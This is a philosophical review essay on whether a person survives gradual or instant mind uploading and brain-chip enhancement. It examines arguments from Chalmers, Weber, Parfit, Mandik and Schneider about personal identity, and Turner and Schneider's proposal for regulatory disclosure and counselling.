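Corabi and Schneider argued in 2012 that gradual uploading fails for the same reason as instant uploading. They thought there would be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a functional copy of the brain comes into existence. The person would then have to jump from the brain to the computer.

Chalmers replied that they had the wrong process in mind. In gradual uploading as he conceives it, a complete working system is present throughout. The system starts out 100% biological, then becomes 99% biological and 1% silicon, and so on. Any movement of the person would therefore happen one neuron at a time.

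This answers the objection as he reports it, at least when the new parts sit where the old ones did. In another version Chalmers describes, tiny devices learn what each neuron does and then transfer its function by radio to a computer elsewhere. This process is also gradual, but halfway through, the person's thinking is divided between the skull and the computer, which might be across the city. Someone who thinks a person must follow a continuous path has reason to object to this version.

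Corabi and Schneider's second argument was that if gradual uploading preserves the continuity of consciousness, it could do so in two places at once, which brings back the problem of copying. Chalmers doubts this because the new parts have to work together with what remains of the brain. A spare set that records the brain's activity without affecting it is only a backup, and two sets that both help to run the brain are most naturally part of one system. He grants that the two sets might later separate into independent people, but he compares this to splitting a conscious brain, which is a problem for everyone, not just for believers in uploading.

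Chalmers's appeal to continuity of consciousness is weaker. He argues that replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt the stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs through the whole process and the original person survives. As Weir reports, Corabi and Schneider replied that there could be experience at every moment while the person having it changed along the way. The argument assumes its conclusion if "continuous" already means that the same person has the experiences, and otherwise survival doesn't follow. Chalmers later wrote that a single stream with different subjects at its start and finish was not obviously inconceivable.

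### From a thousand days to an instant

Many people think they could survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, the kind of procedure the astronaut goes through. Wiley and Koene argue that this position is inconsistent and that a person would survive either both procedures or neither. They connect the two through a third procedure, which replaces every neuron at the same instant.

Wiley and Koene begin by comparing instant replacement with scan-and-copy. They suppose that both produce identical artificial brains, atom for atom, so that only the location differs. But even replacement inside the skull shifts each neuron's function by roughly 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the one it replaces. They see no reason why a person should survive a shift of microns but not one of metres.

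Then they compare instant with gradual replacement. Replacing the whole brain would take about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. If the slow procedure preserves you and the instant one doesn't, then either there is a rate at which a tiny increase is fatal, or you survive less and less as the rate goes up. They find both options arbitrary, since the resulting brain is the same in every case. They argue that it is simpler to suppose that speed has nothing to do with identity. They conclude that you survive either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither, and they think you survive both.

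This is another series of small steps, so one could object that it is another sorites. Wiley and Koene answer that in a real sorites everyone agrees that the ends differ, as a heap differs from a grain, whereas here that is disputed. They are right, but the smallness of the steps can't settle that dispute, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

It also doesn't help much that the resulting brains are exactly alike. Two espresso machines can be exactly alike, and which one you bought depends on its history. Likewise, a brain replaced bit by bit and a brain built separately differ in their history.

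### Old parts and new parts

The philosopher Clas Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, tries to identify what matters in that history. He starts with an ordinary object, a car. If a garage replaces its worn parts over the years, you still have the same car. If the mechanics throw away every part at once and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. So speed seems to matter for cars, and Weber sees no reason to assume that people are different.

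He thinks that immanent causation matters, rather than speed in itself. In immanent causation, a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and somebody put the original matter back in exactly the same arrangement, the result would be a replica, because the statue's earlier states would not have produced it in the right way.

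Gradual replacement can preserve immanent causation because new parts become old ones. Weber gives the example of an object with 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, then after ten units 97 of the parts at work are old and three are new, so he puts the level of immanent causation at 97%. The level is 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all 100 are replaced at once.

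By this reasoning, slow replacement leaves you with one brain that gradually turns from biological to silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy each destroy one brain and supply another. Weber adds a widely held view of personal identity, that you survive as long as your brain continues to exist and support your mental life. On that view, you could survive the slow procedure but not the other two. He says it is reasonable to prefer the gradual version, but doesn't claim to have proved that the procedures differ in this way.

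He also accepts that there may be borderline cases in which it is indeterminate whether you survive, as there presumably are for trees and cars. We can't imagine such a case from the inside, because we would have to imagine a borderline experience, but he argues that this doesn't make it impossible.

Weber's answer to Wiley and Koene is good, but a great deal depends on how long a new part takes to become an old one. The procedure that replaces a million neurons a second finishes in a day. If an artificial neuron needs a minute to become part of the brain, more than 99.9% of the working parts are old at any time, and the patient should be safe. If it needs a month, the procedure ends before any new part has become old, so no old parts are left. Weber says that new neurons become old parts by taking an active role in the brain's work, but he doesn't say how much work is enough, and it is hard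 to think of an experiment that could determine this.

Appealing to immanent causation also risks circularity. Causation is immanent only if the earlier and later states belong to the same thing, so we seem to need to know whether the brain has persisted before we can say how much immanent causation there is. Counting old parts doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because a part becomes old when the original object incorporates it. We can rely on settled practice for cars and trees, but not for a half-silicon brain.

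If Weber is right, the first step of Schneider's 1% argument fails, because the patient after the hundredth visit differs in a relevant way from the duplicate on the planet. But his view also conflicts with patternism. The pattern is the same whether the replacement takes a thousand days or an instant, so if only the slow version preserves you, you are not just a pattern. Mind Matters (2025), an opinion site, makes the same point against Kurzweil, whose 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* suggests that a copy probably isn't you but that gradual replacement would preserve you. Kurzweil could use Weber's account to defend this position, but he would then have to say that a person depends on a particular piece of hardware continuing to exist, even if it ends up made of silicon.

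## What should someone do who cannot tell whether they would survive?

There is no test or agreed theory for determining whether a buyer of brain chips will still exist after the last operation. Some transhumanists don't mind, because they think her survival was never the important question. Schneider thinks it is. In 2008 she asked transhumanists for a better theory, and by 2020 she was advising people who had to decide without one.

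### Enhancement without a self

Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, speaks for those who don't mind. He argues that transhumanists have inherited two conflicting ideas of the self. Locke thought that memory holds the self together and that this self has interests to pursue. Hume thought memory only creates the illusion of such a self, and Hughes believes that neuroscience supports Hume. For example, when surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the halves can pursue conflicting goals. Hughes expects enhancement to make the illusion harder to maintain. If people could record and share their memories, he asks how much of someone else's life you could remember before you began to doubt who you were.

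Hughes complains that Schneider does not address transhumanists like him. The complaint doesn't fit her 2008 working paper, though Hughes was citing the version published in 2009, which may differ. In the working paper, Schneider thanks him for his comments, cites him in a note and allows that someone who denies the self might enhance for the sake of a successor. But she gives this position only a few lines, and her main reply is to ask what could justify a decision to enhance if not that it will "somehow improve who you are."

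Mandik points out that people reasonably care about things that will outlast them, such as their descendants, their books and their species. Schneider later told John Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, a 2020 interview for Scientific American, that after hundreds of years of being herself she might long for a change and enhance, even knowing that it could end her existence. She said her "descendant" would carry on.

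But such reasons give little support to the usual case for enhancement. Someone who only wants the universe to contain more intelligence has no particular reason to make it out of her own brain, since she could pay for a new artificial mind and keep her brain too.

Hughes also responds to Schneider's point that we can't choose among social conventions about persons without some view of what persons are. He suggests that society might keep the fiction of personal identity because people are better off with it, much as courts might go on holding criminals responsible even if neuroscientists showed that nobody chooses freely. We could then choose conventions by their effects on welfare. But this wouldn't help the customer, who would still want to know whether she was going to wake up even if parliament declared every upload to be the same person as the original.

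### Parfit and what matters

In 2008 Schneider grouped Parfit with the Buddha as someone who thinks there is no survival because there is no person. But Parfit compared persons with nations, as Weir explains, and in that comparison persons exist, just as England does. He also had a criterion of survival, psychological continuity that does not branch, so he belongs with the psychological theorists.

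The mistake is understandable, since Parfit rejected the soul and appealed to Buddhist ideas, and Hughes also describes Parfit's view as a no-self view. Schneider still pairs Parfit with the Buddha in a passage about alien philosophers in *Artificial You*, which Coseru (2024) quotes in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*. A year after the book, Turner and Schneider attributed the claim that there is no person only to the Buddha, and cited Parfit for psychological continuity.

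Coseru, a philosopher who works on Buddhism, doubts that the Buddha is much help to transhumanists either. One Buddhist school held that persons are real, partly because killing makes no sense unless there is someone to kill. The Mahāyāna tradition, by contrast, holds that the whole universe is an illusion, including the self, and that even the mind does not withstand analysis. If so, there is no more reason to believe in a transferable brain pattern than in a self.

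Parfit's actual view gives transhumanists a better reply to Schneider. He thought that people survive from day to day, but that survival is not what they should care about. Suppose a machine transfers your psychological states to a computer and destroys your brain. On Parfit's theory, the upload is you. If a second computer also receives those states, the two uploads are different people with equal claims to be you, so neither is you, and you have ceased to exist. Yet you have lost nothing that made the single upload as good as ordinary survival. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure, and concluded that we should care about psychological continuity rather than identity.

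He reached the same conclusion from cases of partial change. If the decision whether to call someone with a half-silicon brain "you" is partly arbitrary, it would be strange to treat it as a matter of life and death.

Anyone who accepts Parfit's view that survival isn't what matters can reject the second step of Schneider's core argument, that an enhancement benefits you only if you survive it. At least, they can say that its benefits may be worth having for much the same reasons even if you don't survive. But Weir argues that transhumanists can't use Parfit so easily. They urge people to become posthuman so that they can escape death and enjoy the results, which assumes that one's own survival matters a great deal. They also say that survival is possible because a person is only a pattern, but if Parfit is right, survival doesn't matter on that kind of view.

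The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks Parfit reasoned in the wrong direction. In his example, someone loves cubes but is indifferent to six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that these are the same thing, she should start valuing the solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness may well prize it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

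The right comparison depends on what someone wants from survival. A mother who wants her children to grow up with somebody who remembers their early years can get that from continuity. But if she wants to be there herself, in some deeper sense than continuity provides, she is more like the owner of the amethyst.

Even if Sosa is wrong, Parfit's view supports only modest concern for a later person who is continuous with you, and less as the continuity weakens. The superintelligence of 2600 in Schneider's story has so little in common with the buyer of 2025 that, on this view, the buyer has hardly more reason to care about it than about a stranger. Weir concludes that people who value continuity should prefer enhancements that leave human nature largely as it is. Schneider gives much the same advice but still holds that survival is important.

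### Metaphysical humility

In 2008 Schneider concluded that, without further work on personal identity, a transhumanist "cannot support her case for enhancement". She put the burden of proof on transhumanists but left open that they might meet it. By 2019 she seemed less hopeful that anyone would meet it soon. In an essay on the future of the mind that January, she wrote that she liked "living in that space of humility" where human knowledge runs out. In *Artificial You* she recommended metaphysical humility, meaning caution about any claim that a person would survive a radical enhancement, because theories of the person remain in dispute.

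The book keeps most of the original argument. In the extract that Nautilus published as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider still argues that survival depends on essential properties, that copying refutes patternism, and that uploading can kill. In her description of the no-self view, the enhancer now hopes for a "successor" instead of a "closest continuent". She also renames materialism "brain-based materialism" and adds to it the claim that thought depends on the brain and cannot transfer to another material.

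The larger change is that the book addresses potential customers, whereas the 2008 essay challenged transhumanists and bioethicists. The book opens in 2045 with a shopper at the Center for Mind Design, a store that sells brain upgrades such as Human Calculator, for mathematical genius, and Zen Garden, for the meditative states of a Zen master. The store may soon offer a bundle called Merge, which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

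Schneider doesn't apply her humility evenly. Turner and Schneider write that there is too much disagreement to say whether enhancements such as uploading would extend life or end it. But in the interview with Horgan, published the same year, she said she was convinced that uploading would only create a doppelganger. She may think the argument from copying is strong enough to settle that case but not the others, though several philosophers reject that argument. If disagreement among experts is a reason for humility about brain chips, it seems to be a reason for humility about uploads too.

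Turner and Schneider also advise buyers to distinguish the survival of consciousness from the survival of the person. An upload might be conscious and still be somebody else. Schneider expects the question about consciousness to be easier to answer, because doctors could check whether patients lose any part of their experience when chips replace brain tissue, a procedure she calls the chip test. No such test exists for identity, because a person and her conscious duplicate would have the same memories and both would sincerely say they had survived.

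For readers who reject humility and feel sure of the psychological theory, Turner and Schneider suggest that diaries, phones and wearable cameras might strengthen the links between earlier and later selves. These tools could recover memories that would otherwise be lost, for instance in someone with Alzheimer's disease. Turner and Schneider are less sure that the tools would help under narrative theories, which also require a person to make a connected story of her life, because a story written by a device might be a biography rather than an autobiography.

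The suggestion about memory seems right when a photograph prompts someone to remember, but more doubtful when the device only supplies information. A nurse could also read the patient's diary without becoming continuous with the patient.

### A warning on the box

Turner and Schneider propose that a government agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration regulate brain enhancement devices. Sellers would have to disclose the dispute over personal identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They also point to genetic testing, where many American medical centres require patients to talk to a counsellor before the test and again when the results arrive.

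The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug label can list how many people in a trial had a stroke, but nobody can quantify the chance that a memory chip replaces its owner with somebody else. Counselling is a better model, since the counsellor could explain what follows from each theory and leave the customer to decide. Regulators would still need to choose which devices require counselling, even though philosophers have failed to settle where that line falls.

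Turner and Schneider don't spell out one good argument for the proposal. Regulators normally catch a dangerous product when customers complain or die. If buyers did not survive an enhancement but were replaced by convincing successors, every successor would report that the operation had gone well. Years of such reports would be no evidence that buyers had survived, so a warning before the sale may be their only protection.

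Turner and Schneider provisionally prefer biological enhancements, such as therapies that extend the life of the brain, to chips that replace brain tissue. Their reasoning can be read as a search for options that are safe on more than one theory. To survive, you need to keep enough of your brain if you are your brain, or your memories and character if you are a psychological continuity. An enhancement that preserves all of these should be safe on either theory, though they warn that a very radical one might still fail.

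The safety of an enhancement, then, seems to depend mostly on whether it is gradual and leaves brain tissue in place, rather than on whether it is biological. A gene therapy that transformed someone's personality in a week would break psychological continuity, while a chip that works alongside intact tissue might preserve it. Turner and Schneider accept the point about chips and allow those that supplement the brain. Schneider told Horgan that she herself prefers slow biological changes that neither damage the brain nor shift her abilities too suddenly.

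The Library of Congress reported in *25 for 25, "Artificial You"* (2025) that brain chips for mood disorders and artificial hippocampi to help people form memories were already in development. These are treatments, and a device that helps a patient form new memories should strengthen psychological continuity. They would raise serious doubt about whether the patient would survive only if they replaced a great deal of brain tissue or changed the patient's character far more than existing treatments do.

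### Metaphysical daring

In their joint chapter, Schneider and Mandik describe a precautionary stance, under which nobody should enhance themselves by moving from carbon to silicon until it is clear that consciousness survives the change. They contrast this stance with what Mandik calls metaphysical daring, and say a pluralistic society should make room for both.

Mandik calls people daring if they risk an avoidable harm for a gain they couldn't otherwise have, without knowing which they will get. Metaphysical daring is taking such a risk with your own survival, and it comes in degrees. Stepping into a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an identical one on Mars takes some daring. Accepting a computer simulation of your body as yourself takes more, and accepting a rough simulation of your brain alone takes more still. The most daring people would accept as themselves a mind that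 a program had reconstructed from their Twitter and Facebook posts.

Mandik thinks argument will never settle who is right. In *Interview of me on mind uploading* (Mandik 2015), he calls the dispute "irresoluble by argumentation" and turns to evolution. Suppose Mary thinks she can survive through digital backups and Bob thinks he can't. Mary makes copies, which share her outlook and make more copies. Bob makes none, and one accident can finish him. Over time there will be many beings with Mary's opinion and few with Bob's. (To avoid assuming that software can believe anything, Mandik speaks of "quasi-beliefs", states that play the same causal role as beliefs.)

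Lower standards for survival have the further advantage of requiring less storage. Mandik cites an estimate of 10⁴⁵ bits for everything in a human body and 10¹⁵ bits for a coarser record of the brain. Another writer thinks a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, could hold a person's mannerisms, memories, beliefs and values. Someone satisfied with the terabyte could store 125 backups in the space of one brain record. So selection would favour whoever thinks survival requires the least, whether or not they are right.

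Mandik carefully distinguishes fitness from truth. A religion that forbids contraception may outgrow its rivals, but that is no evidence for its doctrines. The argument also gives Mary no reason to think that she will be among the uploaded beings, though it gives good reason to expect many beings like her. In Mandik's set-up, the scan destroys the brain, so Mary risks her life on the first upload, and only the later copies carry little risk.

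He replies that someone might still value the outcome, much as people want their children or their team to do well. That makes uploading understandable as a kind of legacy, but Mary wanted backups so that she would survive. If they offered only a legacy, she might prefer to keep her brain and have children.

### One upload, two buyers

Suppose two people are considering the same destructive upload, which would give 1,000 years of life to anyone who survives it. One is healthy and expects to live another 40 years. The other has a brain tumour and a month to live. If they only want to maximise their expected years of life, the healthy person should upload once she thinks her chance of surviving is above 40 in 1,000, or 4%. For the patient, the threshold is about one in 12,000.

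Separating consciousness from identity helps in estimating the chance of survival. Suppose the healthy buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer will be conscious, and a 10% chance that a conscious upload would be her. Her chance of survival is then 5%, so by the rule of expected years she should go ahead. Few people would accept a 95% risk of death on those terms. The rule also justifies more reckless choices as the promised lifespan grows. If the promise is a million years, a 0.004% chance of survival is enough.

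A sensible healthy buyer would wait. If she lives out most of her 40 years first, she can make the same choice later with much less to lose. The only risk in waiting is that she dies suddenly in the meantime.

A dying patient can't wait, and Schneider has imagined herself in that position. She told Horgan that if a brain tumour left her with a month to live, she might have little to lose by trying brain chips and might "make a leap of faith". She would not upload even then, because she is convinced that the upload would be someone else. A terminal illness makes a small chance of survival worth taking, but she thinks uploading offers none.

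A patient who agrees with Parfit could decide without knowing whether the upload would be her. She might think it worth giving up her last month so that someone with her memories and affections could bring up her children. She would then need to know whether the upload would be conscious and would care for the children as she does.

### Schneider's own transhumanism

Despite her doubts, Schneider told Horgan that she still considered herself a transhumanist, and that transhumanism had enthralled her as a college student. She hopes that technology will cure diseases, extend life radically and improve the minds of people who want this, but she thinks some of the movement's goals, especially uploading, are ill-conceived. In the January 2019 essay she called herself "techno-progressive" and argued that individuals and the wider culture, not AI companies, should decide the future of the mind.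 Her position seems to have changed little since. When the Library of Congress summarised the book in November 2025, it gave the same account of her worry about identity as she had in 2019.

Reviewers have differed over how much the book achieves. Vaidya and Krishnaswamy (2024) praise the book as "exploratory, rather than one-sided" in *Susan Schneider on artificial consciousness and moral standing*. Coseru agrees with Schneider that patternism fails but thinks she takes the prospect of merging with machines too seriously. In his view, a person is an organism, and an organism is a process rather than a thing. It persists by constantly rebuilding itself from matter and energy in its surroundings, which microchips don't do. He concludes that replacing or transferring parts such as brain cells cannot enhance a person.

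This seems too strong. Surgeons replace heart valves and hip joints with parts that never rebuild themselves, and the organism survives. Coseru could reply that brain cells are more central to the process than a valve is. But he would then have to say how many brain cells a person can lose, and he is no better able to do that than Schneider is.
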